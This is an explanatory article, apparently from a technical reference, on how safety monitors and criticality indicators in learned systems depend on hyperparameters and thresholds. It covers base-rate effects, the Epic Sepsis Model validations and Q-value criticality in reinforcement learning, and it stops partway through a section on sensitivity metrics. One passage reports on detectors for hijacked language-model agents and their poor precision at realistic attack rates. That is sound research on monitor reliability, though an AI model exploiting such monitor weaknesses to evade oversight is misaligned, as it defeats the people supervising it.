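# Hyperparameter sensitivity and calibration of safety and criticality indicators in learned systems

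## How a learned score becomes an alert

A safety monitor checks a machine-learning system while it runs and raises an alert when something appears to be going wrong. Engineers attach monitors to the neural networks that detect pedestrians for self-driving cars, hospitals run them on patient records, and software companies use them to catch harmful requests to language models. Most monitors compute a single number from a learned model and raise the alert when that number crosses a fixed value. The number depends on choices made in building the model and the monitor, such as how fast the model learned or how long a stretch of recent data to average over. Changing one of these choices can change the number, even if the model performs its main task as well as before. Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much the number changes. Calibration is the process of establishing what the number means and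 which value should trigger the alert.

Traditional monitors in robotics are simple. For example, one may compare a robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why learned perception is harder to monitor. A laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and an emergency brake that stopped for every object would leave the vehicle barely usable. Telling the two apart takes a neural network, which can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its unadjusted confidence cannot serve as a warning of failure.

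### The chain and its settings

The first step is training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a model's internal parameters until its outputs fit the training data. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and the algorithm does not learn. Examples are the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, and, for an agent that learns from rewards, the discount factor, which is the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. Changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, also produces a different model.

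A program uses the trained model to compute an indicator, a number that should rise when a situation is dangerous or consequential. For an image classifier, the indicator may be one minus the probability the network assigns to its top answer. For a reinforcement-learning agent, it may be criticality, which is how much the choice of action in a situation affects the outcome. The computation has its own settings, which can affect whether a case raises an alert. Suppose a model converts an internal score z into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where the designer chooses the temperature T. A case with z = 2 gets the value 0.88 if T is 1 and 0.73 if T is 2. If the alert threshold is 0.8, the case raises an alert when T is 1 but not when T is 2, even though the trained model is the same.

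Many systems produce a new indicator value every second or every few minutes, and designers smooth these values before acting on them, for example by taking the average or maximum over a window. They may also mute the monitor for a while after each alert. Suppose nine of ten successive values are 0.1 and the other is 0.9. Their average is 0.18 and their maximum is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum triggers an alert. A longer window dilutes the spike further under averaging, but keeps the maximum high for longer.

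The last step is to set the threshold, the indicator value at which the system raises an alert. An indicator together with the rule that turns it into an alert is called a monitor, or in some papers a "supervisor" or "detector". The threshold depends on further choices, mainly the data the designer uses to set it and the error rate the designer aims for. Earlier changes to the system also affect what the threshold means. If a threshold of 0.8 worked at one temperature or for one seed, changing either one changes the distribution of the values it is applied to. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that research on monitors for neural networks has mostly focused on better scores and paid little attention to choosing the threshold, although a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave a system unsafe.

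### Misses, spurious alerts and rare danger

A miss is a dangerous situation that raises no alert, and a spurious alert is one raised in a safe situation. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is the share of dangerous situations that raise an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations that raise one. The monitor's operating point is the pair of these rates at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold can lower both rates, but it cannot lower one and raise the other.

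Researchers often prefer a measure that involves no threshold, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A high AUROC means that a good threshold probably exists, but Dang and colleagues note that it does not guarantee the threshold is easy to find.

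Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common danger is as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. If 100 of 10,000 situations are dangerous, a monitor with a detection rate of 90 percent gives 90 correct alerts. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it also gives 495 false alerts in the 9,900 safe situations, so its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent without changing the detection rate reduces the false alerts to 99 and raises precision to about 48 percent. Slightly more than half of the alerts are still wrong because safe situations outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

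In general, if p is the share of situations that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The ratio of correct to spurious alerts is p/(1 − p) multiplied by d/f. In the example with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, d/f is 18 and p/(1 − p) is 1/99, which gives 2 correct alerts for every 11 spurious ones. If danger were ten times rarer, with 10 dangerous situations in 10,000, even the better monitor would give 9 correct alerts against about 100 spurious ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) expresses this as a limit, in which precision goes to zero as the event becomes rarer if the detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right in 99 percent of the 10,000 situations above. Spurious alerts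 waste effort, and people who receive too many of them stop responding and may ignore the correct ones.

The example favors the stricter monitor by holding detection at 90 percent while the false-alarm rate drops by four-fifths, which requires a better indicator. Raising the threshold alone usually causes more misses. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes this tradeoff in a screening system that flags people who match many suspicious attributes. As the required number of matches rises, false flags fall very quickly, but beyond a certain point the system also misses true targets, and precision may level off or improve more slowly than a calculation with fixed detection would suggest.

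Medical statisticians have known about the base-rate problem for decades, but evaluations still leave it out. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report the AUROC and rarely the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) at the thresholds in use. This omission matters for newer systems too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors designed to flag when an attacker has taken control of a language model that uses software tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision would be only 7.6 percent, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, if 2 percent of the agent's runs contained an attack, and 0.4 percent if one run in a thousand did.

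The formula hides differences among safe cases because the false-alarm rate is an average over them. At the same 2 percent attack rate, the precision of the study's detector would be 11.7 percent if all the safe runs were ordinary ones, and 3.9 percent if all of them were "hard negatives", safe runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A report of precision therefore needs to state how rare the danger was and what the safe cases were like.

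### Two meanings of calibration

Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold so that the monitor meets a stated error rate, such as a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Probability calibration means adjusting the score so that it can be read as the probability of danger. Of the cases scored 20 percent, for example, 20 percent should turn out dangerous. Papers call both "calibration", but the two are largely independent. An indicator measured in arbitrary units can have a well-calibrated threshold. A score that assigned 1 percent to each of the 10,000 situations above would be perfectly calibrated as a probability but useless as a monitor, because it would not distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

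Good ranking guarantees neither. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. If every score is halved, the AUROC doesn't change, but no case can reach a threshold of 0.6 anymore, and a case that used to get 20 percent now gets 10. The temperature change in the earlier example has the same effect, but less visibly. A retrained model can therefore look unchanged in an evaluation that reports only the AUROC and still behave quite differently behind a fixed threshold.

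The hijacking study's recurrent neural network ranked cases better than the detector described above, with an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision at a 2 percent attack rate was also higher, at 23.8 percent, so it may well be the better detector. However, the researchers had set its threshold for a detection rate of 80 percent, and it detected only 68 percent of attacks in the test data.

### The quantile rule and its sampling error

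Dang and colleagues found that papers on monitors tend to state only that the threshold should let a high proportion of ordinary inputs pass. The quantile rule sets an exact proportion. A designer collects a calibration set of safe cases, kept apart from the training and test data, computes the indicator for each, and puts the threshold where 1 percent of the values exceed it, or ten in a set of 1,000. Much of the rule's appeal is that it needs no examples of danger, but without them the detection rate remains unknown.

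Without a correction, the rule sets the threshold slightly too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on methods that derive error rates from the ranks of calibration scores, gives the correction. If a new safe case comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps created by the sorted calibration scores. A threshold with ten calibration cases above it has eleven gaps above it, so the expected false-alarm rate is 11/1,001, or 1.1 percent. Leaving nine cases above the threshold lowers the expected rate to 10/1,001, just under the target.

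That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. In practice the designer has one set and one threshold, and the realised rate will differ from the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that running the procedure twice with fresh calibration data gives two different rates, even when each threshold is checked on an unlimited number of new cases. For independent cases without tied scores, the realised rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for a target rate α and n calibration cases. With α at 1 percent and n at 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points.

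This scatter is large relative to a target of 1 percent. Roughly two calibration sets in three would give a realised rate between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. In the example of the 10,000 situations, with detection held at 90 percent, those two rates produce about 68 and 130 spurious alerts, with precision of 57 and 41 percent. The scatter is large because only about ten cases determine where the threshold falls, however many lie well below it. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.1 points takes about ten thousand safe cases.

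With a small calibration set, the realised error rate can be far above the target. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, calculate that with 30 calibration points and a target of 10 percent, the realised rate has a 15 percent chance of exceeding 15 percent and a 4 percent chance of exceeding 20 percent. They also show that dependence among the calibration cases changes the distribution of the realised rate. A thousand video frames from one drive may hold much less information than a thousand frames from separate drives, in which case the formula above is too optimistic. Formal threshold guarantees for alarms that run continuously start from the same rule and have to deal with this dependence.

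Sampling error limits how small a hyperparameter effect a study can detect. Suppose a team retrains a model with a new seed, resets the threshold on 1,000 fresh cases, and sees the false-alarm rate rise from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. The increase may be due to sampling error alone rather than the new seed.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used one such chain for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, because early treatment saves lives. They adopted a model that Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, released in 2018. It computes a sepsis score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used.

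The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7 percent). With the threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations and detected 33 percent of the sepsis cases. Precision was 12 percent, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18 percent of patients at random would have detected 18 percent of the cases at a precision of 7 percent. The model did only slightly better than chance, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.63.

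Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's own account, quotes Singh's explanation that the developers identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team removed scores that came after an intervention. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, arguing in part that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it could not have raised the detection rate above the one case in three already found.

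These figures are for the original version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, an ensemble of decision trees that a hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. The new version outperformed the original at every site. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

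To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues looked up the threshold at which the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% detection | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
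| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The score threshold needed for the same detection rate ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have detected fewer than 60 percent of its cases, a problem the AUROC would not have revealed. The precision column shows the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth's scores ranked patients best and gave the lowest false-alarm rate of the four sites, yet a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, where the false-alarm rate was three times as high but sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds were chosen from the same data as the results, so the table shows the operating points that were available at each site. A hospital that fixed its threshold beforehand would probably have ended up at a different operating point.

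*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version, which ran silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. The AUROC was 0.89, but the scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities. A score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk, and precision never rose above 50 percent, even at high thresholds that few patients reached. At a threshold of 9, which best balanced the rates of missed cases and false alarms, the model detected 82 percent of cases with a false-alarm rate of 19 percent and a precision of 11 percent. Under the definition of sepsis that US hospitals use for quality reporting, the AUROC rose to 0.94 but precision fell to about 7 percent. Only 1.2 percent of encounters met that definition, compared with 2.9 percent for the earlier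 one.

Settings that act over time also matter here. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations with the version that Epic ships before any local training, at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counting each hospitalisation once, by its highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5 percent, or six false alerts for every true one. When they instead took the highest score of the preceding two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They consider the per-patient figure inflated, partly because it discards the false alerts that septic patients trigger long before onset. The hourly figure also depends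 on arbitrary windows, but it is closer to what a ward nurse would experience.

Hospitals often mute the monitor for some hours after an alert to spare staff repeated alerts. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same muting period and found that the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely above chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis tend to set off false alerts early in their stay, so the monitor is muted when a correct alert would have come.

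## Exploration settings and the criticality an agent reports

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that selects actions, to increase the total reward. A reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many algorithms train a neural network to estimate Q-values, which gives the agent an estimate for every available action at each step.

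A state is critical when the Q-values of its actions differ widely. In Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but a wrong move loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. A monitor could compute the spread of the Q-values at every step and call a human operator when the spread is large. This method needs no examples of accidents and no second model. However, Q-values are learned estimates, so their spread depends on how the agent explored during training, the scale of its rewards and the random seed.

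### Several statistics for one idea

The difference between the best and the worst action comes from research on adversarial attacks. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used it to find when disturbing an agent's input would do the most damage. They subtracted the smallest action probability from the largest. If an agent output Q-values instead, they first converted them with the softmax function, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T) for a chosen temperature T. In five Atari games, attacking only when the difference exceeded a threshold reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter of the attacks.

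In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) used criticality to show people what a robot had learned. They count a state as critical if the policy's entropy in that state is below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and it is lowest when the policy always picks the same one. They found an alternative definition, based on the largest Q-value minus the average, more reliable in practice. Because ordinary training can produce a policy so deterministic that every state looks critical, they trained with a bonus for entropy. The indicator therefore also depends on the weight of that bonus.

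Variance is the third common choice. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) define criticality as the variability of the expected return across actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suggest estimating it with a normalised variance of the Q-values. They note that this variance may be low on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn into the wall would be a disaster but most other actions are harmless. As one refinement, they consider weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it.

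That weighting can greatly change the result. Suppose a state has two actions worth 1 and 0, and the policy picks the better one 99 percent of the time. The variance is 0.25 with equal weights, but only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, with the policy's own weights. Li (2025) proves in *The Variance of Thought* that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the policy-weighted variance cannot exceed one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities, which is about 0.02 here. A very confident policy therefore has a variance close to zero even where a wrong action would lose all the reward. This suits Li's purpose of finding the choices that cause results to vary while a language model learns to reason, but it would not suit a monitor that should warn of serious mistakes.

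Methods differ even on whether low or high entropy marks a critical state. Huang and colleagues look for low entropy, whereas *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, looks for high entropy because critical states had clearly higher entropy in its experiments. *DiVeR* (2026) likewise treats a wide spread among a robot policy's sampled actions as a sign of criticality. The samples lie close together while the arm moves freely and scatter just before it grasps an object. Either approach can be right, because a policy trained with an entropy bonus learns to act randomly where nothing is at stake, while a policy trained without one may vary its actions mainly where it has not converged on one. Applying a rule developed for one kind of agent to the other could therefore flag the non-critical states and miss the critical ones.

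*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives an example showing that the statistics can differ on which of two states is more dangerous. In state A, one of 21 actions leads to a reward of 100 and the other twenty lead to −100. In state B, the 21 rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. Departing from the best action lowers the reward by 200 in state A, while a random action in state B lowers it by 100 on average. Yet the variance of the rewards is about 1,814 in A and 3,667 in B, so a variance-based monitor would rank B higher even though the loss there is smaller.

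| Statistic | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Q-values | 1,814 | 3,667 |
| Largest minus smallest Q-value | 200 | 200 |
| Largest minus average Q-value | 190 | 100 |
| Largest minus smallest softmax probability, T = 100 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Largest minus smallest softmax probability, T = 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The largest Q-value minus the average equals the expected loss from one uniformly random action, provided the Q-values are correct. In state A it is 190 rather than 200 because a random draw picks the best action one time in 21. The plain range is the same in both states. The softmax version ranks the states correctly at both temperatures, but a threshold of 0.5 would trigger no alert at T = 100 and an alert in both states at T = 10.

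### The scale of the rewards

Variance has another property that matters for thresholds. If a designer doubles every reward and the policy stays the same, every Q-value doubles, because a Q-value is a weighted sum of expected rewards. The average over the actions doubles too, and so does each action's distance from that average. Variance is the mean of the squared distances, so it quadruples:

Var(2Q) = mean of (2Q − 2·average)² = 4 · Var(Q).

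Multiplying the rewards by any constant c multiplies the variance of the action values by c². If c is positive, the best policy and the danger stay the same. But a threshold of 0.5 would not flag a state with two actions worth 1 and 0, where the variance is 0.25, and would flag the same state if the rewards were doubled, because the variance would then be 1.

The variance of Q-values across actions can differ between published versions of the same test environment because their rewards differ. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, built a maze of 121 cells in which a column of cliffs with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The goal gives a reward of 1 and a cliff gives −1. A later version, described below, gives 10 for the goal and −1 for a cliff. In the gap, moving up or down leads over the cliff,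 while moving left or right keeps the goal within reach. Ignoring discounting, the four Q-values there are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the original and 10, 10, −1 and −1 in the later version. The variance is therefore 1 in the original and about 30 in the later version, although the same moves are fatal in both.

The discount factor has a similar effect. If one action leads to a reward 20 steps later and the alternatives lead to nothing, the gap between their Q-values is proportional to γ^20. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 shrinks that gap by a factor of 2.3 and the variance of the Q-values by a factor of 5.2. Other statistics also depend on scale. Doubling the rewards doubles the range of the Q-values, and in the softmax version it is equivalent to halving the temperature.

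Karino and colleagues avoid the issue by using ranks. They flag the 10 percent of states with the highest variance or, where there are too many states to enumerate, set the threshold from recently visited ones. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the ranking, so the same states stay above the threshold. However, the rule flags a tenth of the reference states whether or not any of them is dangerous. That is acceptable for their purpose of speeding up learning by exploring less in critical states. In the maze, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450 over 100 runs per method, so the statistic is clearly informative.

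### Criticality that fades during training

The effect of exploration is harder for the designer to see than reward scale. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked this effect through training. They trained deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that output one Q-value per action, and measured criticality as the equally weighted variance of those Q-values.

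A deep Q-network usually explores by taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Training starts with a large ε and reduces it. The study compared two schedules for doing so. The fixed schedule depends only on time. In episode i, with a share p of the training still to come,

ε(i) = max(ε_min, ε_max · e^(−λ(1 − p))).

The adaptive schedule depends on performance. If the average reward so far exceeds its previous best, then

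ε(i) = max(ε_min, λ · ε(i − 1)),

and otherwise

ε(i) = min(ε(i − 1), ε(i − 1)/λ).

λ is a rate of decay in the fixed schedule, but in the adaptive schedule it is a factor that must be below 1 for ε to fall. Dividing ε by such a factor gives a larger number, so the minimum in the last formula is always the old value. The adaptive schedule therefore holds ε constant when progress stalls and never raises it.

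The first environment was a version of the cliff maze in which the agent can occupy any position, not just a cell. The gap is 0.3 units high and each step is 0.5 units long, so a move up or down inside the gap always ends on the cliff. The researchers trained five agents per schedule for 2,000 episodes, with ε between 0.9 and 0.01, and saved each network every 100 episodes. Rewards levelled off around episode 1,200 and were similar under both schedules. The number of visits to the gap was also similar, at about 5,700 for the fixed schedule and 6,000 for the adaptive one.

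The study shows criticality maps from one run per schedule at episodes 200, 500, 1,200 and 1,900. In these maps, the criticality of the gap and its surroundings faded during training under the fixed schedule but persisted under the adaptive one. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call the fading "unlearning" and consider it a safety problem because it can't be detected from the reward.

The second environment was a highway simulator in which the agent can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The researchers again trained five agents per schedule, this time for 50,000 steps. They then computed the criticality of four traffic scenarios built by hand so that a wrong action would risk a crash. In scenario 4, the agent has to pass between the vehicles ahead without slowing down, because others are close behind.

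| Scenario | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peak near episode 900, then gradual decline | Decline after episode 1,500 |
| 2 | Sharp drop after episode 1,000, with fluctuations | Gradual increase |
| 3 | Gradual decline | Gradual increase |
| 4 | Sharp drop after episode 1,000, with fluctuations | Sharp increase, with large differences between runs |

Under the fixed schedule, the decline began once exploration had mostly ended, while the reward was still improving. By the end of training the two groups earned similar rewards, so reward alone would have given no reason to expect different values from a criticality monitor.

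The result also affects how to interpret earlier work. Karino and colleagues traced how the ten most critical states changed during training in a simulated walking task, and assumed that the final network's values were correct. If criticality can fade, an earlier checkpoint may identify critical states better than the last one.

### Diversity or forgetting

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues propose that an agent needs two things to estimate criticality well: enough visits to critical states, and diverse experience there, including of what wrong actions do. Visit counts were similar, so they don't explain the difference. The evidence for diverse experience is weaker, and in the maze some of it counts against the proposal. The fixed-schedule agents chose among the four actions more evenly and kept taking the fatal moves up and down until about episode 750, while the adaptive agents overwhelmingly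 moved left and right. In the maze, the adaptive agents' ε also fell faster. The adaptive agents therefore kept the criticality of the gap despite exploring less at random and taking a less varied set of actions.

The paper explains this result in terms of "targeted" diversity, since the adaptive agents had longer episodes and could spend more time around the gap without dying. This explanation may be right, but it differs from the original hypothesis and was drawn from the same data it explains. The adaptive and fixed schedules also differ in both how fast they decay and the form of the decay. A fixed schedule that decayed as quickly as the adaptive one would have shown which of the two matters.

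A rival explanation is forgetting. A deep Q-network learns from a buffer of recent experience, which in the maze held 50,000 entries. When ε is low, fatal moves become rare and eventually drop out of the buffer. The network then receives no corrections for them, while updates for other states and actions continue to shift all of its outputs. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep reinforcement-learning agents forget catastrophic states in this way and periodically return to them. *Trial without Error* (2017) provides more direct evidence. An agent that had mastered Pong still assigned its catastrophic action a probability that fluctuated between 0.000000001 and 0.3. The rate of attempted catastrophes fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that continued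 learning was the cause.

In the original maze, Karino and colleagues stored the Q-values in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so an entry does not change when the agent stops trying that action. After 100,000 steps, when exploration had almost stopped, the gap still had the highest variance of any state. The correct result in the later maze should be similar, since the fatal moves remain fatal and any agent that reaches the goal has to pass through the gap. The fading in the later maze is therefore very probably an error in the network's estimates, not a real change in how much the choice of action matters.

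Forgetting does not explain everything either. The adaptive agents made fewer fatal moves and so should have forgotten them sooner, but their maps still marked the gap as critical. Keeping a sample of early fatal moves in the buffer, without changing the schedule, would test the forgetting explanation directly.

On the highway, a decline in reported criticality may be partly real. Criticality depends on the policy the agent follows after the action, and a better driver can recover from a mistake that would have made a beginner crash. Spielberg and Azaria describe the opposite case, in which a position for a three-point shot in basketball matters more to a professional than to a novice, who would probably miss anyway. Distinguishing a real decline from an estimation error requires an independent measure, such as the loss that follows when a simulator replaces the agent's actions with random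 ones.

Errors in the Q-values can also make a harmless state look critical. Suppose five actions are equally good, but the network's estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected variance across the actions is then 0.25 × 4/5, or 0.2, although the true variance is zero. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a high variance may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than criticality. If the errors shrank as training progressed, some of the decline under the fixed schedule might be an improvement.

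The study also has only five runs per schedule, and each maze map comes from a single run. The maps are normalised, so a region can fade because its own variance falls or because variance elsewhere rises. All four highway scenarios are dangerous by design, and the study gives no comparable curves for ordinary traffic, so readers cannot compute a false-alarm rate or an AUROC from the results.

### What a fixed threshold would have done

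Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test an alert threshold, so we can only infer from their curves how one would behave. Suppose an engineer had set a threshold for the fixed-schedule agent at episode 1,000, slightly below the lowest value among the four scenarios, so that all four raised an alert. If the engineer had kept that threshold while training further for the higher reward, the scenario with the lowest value would probably have dropped below it and been missed. How many of the others were also missed would depend on how far above the threshold they started.

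Applying the threshold to an adaptive agent could instead produce false alerts. Criticality in scenarios 2, 3 and 4 kept rising under the adaptive schedule, so those scenarios would probably still have triggered alerts. If criticality in ordinary traffic rose too, false alerts would have increased, but there are no data on this.

A rank-based threshold, recomputed for every checkpoint, would compensate for a decline that affected all states in the same proportion, but not for one in which the critical states fell in rank relative to the others. The normalised maze maps are only weak evidence of such a fall, because a gap that looks faint next to a few extreme values could still be among the top 10 percent.

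### Other sources of movement

Training length, like exploration settings, can change reported criticality without much effect on performance. Huang and colleagues trained one driving policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The longer-trained policy crashed once every 700 steps on average, and the other once every 640. They extracted ten critical states from each policy. All ten looked reasonable for the longer-trained policy, but two were false positives for the other. The shorter-trained policy also failed in some simple traffic situations that the longer-trained one handled. The difference in critical states was therefore useful, because it revealed a weakness that the crash rates barely showed.

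Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the action with the highest Q-value changes during training on 15 Atari games. In a typical deep Q-network, it changed in about 10 percent of states after a single update, and in about 5 percent even late in training, when performance no longer changed. Most of the switches were not between equivalent actions, and the rate dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They did not measure the variance across actions, but a criticality indicator computed from one checkpoint of such a network probably contains some of the same noise. Averaging the indicator over several neighbouring checkpoints would be an easy precaution.

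The random seed also matters. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. In three runs of the same standard algorithm on a running task, one agent began with a small hop, another with a walk and the third with a medium hop that led into a larger jump. Since Q-values describe what happens under a particular policy, agents that move differently can have different critical states even if all their estimates are correct.

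Training ten agents to find out how much the Q-values vary takes a lot of compute, so Hussing and colleagues looked for a sign that is available within one run. Their agents have two critics, networks that estimate the same Q-values in parallel from shared data. Disagreement between the two critics early in training predicted how much the average Q-values differed between seeds, accounting for 77 percent of the variation across the 18 tasks (R² = 0.77).

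They also prove a bound that applies to the softmax statistic. If the Q-values of two runs differ by at most d in some state, the corresponding softmax policies with temperature T differ by at most 2d/T in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A higher temperature therefore makes the action probabilities more consistent between seeds, but it also flattens them. In the example with 21 actions, raising T from 10 to 100 reduced the statistic for the more dangerous state from 1.00 to 0.23.

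The correlation is good evidence that two critics can be used to identify which tasks produce unstable Q-values. It does not show that they can be used to identify the individual states where a criticality score is unreliable, because Hussing and colleagues compared averages over whole tasks. Average Q-values and criticality can also vary independently. A seed that added 5 to every Q-value would raise the average by 5 but leave the variance across actions unchanged. Measuring how much criticality depends on the seed would require computing it for the same states with several independently trained agents.

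## Measuring how much an indicator depends on its settings

To measure how much an indicator depends on settings other than the seed, such as a learning rate or a window length, researchers also have to build the system at several values and compare the results. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed methods for this, but mainly to study reward, so the methods need some changes to work for indicators.

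### Two metrics for an algorithm

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm sensitive if it performs well only when someone tunes its hyperparameters separately for each environment. Rewards in one environment can be orders of magnitude larger than in another, so they first put all results on a common scale. Let p(e, h) be the average reward during training in environment e with hyperparameter setting h, averaged over seeds. The normalised score is

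Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p5(e)) / (p95(e) − p5(e)),

where p5(e) and p95(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment. The algorithm's sensitivity is

Φ = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(e, h)].

Φ is the average score with the best setting for each environment, minus the average score of the best single setting used everywhere. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.4 in another, B scores 0.5 and 0.9, and C scores 0.8 and 0.7. Separate tuning would use A in the first environment and B in the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single setting is C, which averages 0.75, so Φ is 0.20.

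Their other metric, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the number of hyperparameters that need separate tuning to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score. If the algorithm has n hyperparameters and h* is the best single setting, then

d = n − (the largest number of hyperparameters that can keep their value from h* in every environment),

on condition that the average score stays at or above 0.95 times the first term of Φ. In the example, C reaches only 79 percent of the tuned score, so d is at least 1.

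Adkins and colleagues applied both metrics to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a critic. They varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the two networks, the weight of the entropy bonus, and a parameter that sets the balance between observed rewards and the critic's estimates in the training targets. They tried five values of each, giving 625 settings. They ran plain PPO and six variants at every setting in five simulated locomotion tasks, with 200 runs per combination. The total was more than 4.3 million runs, which took about four and a half GPU-years.

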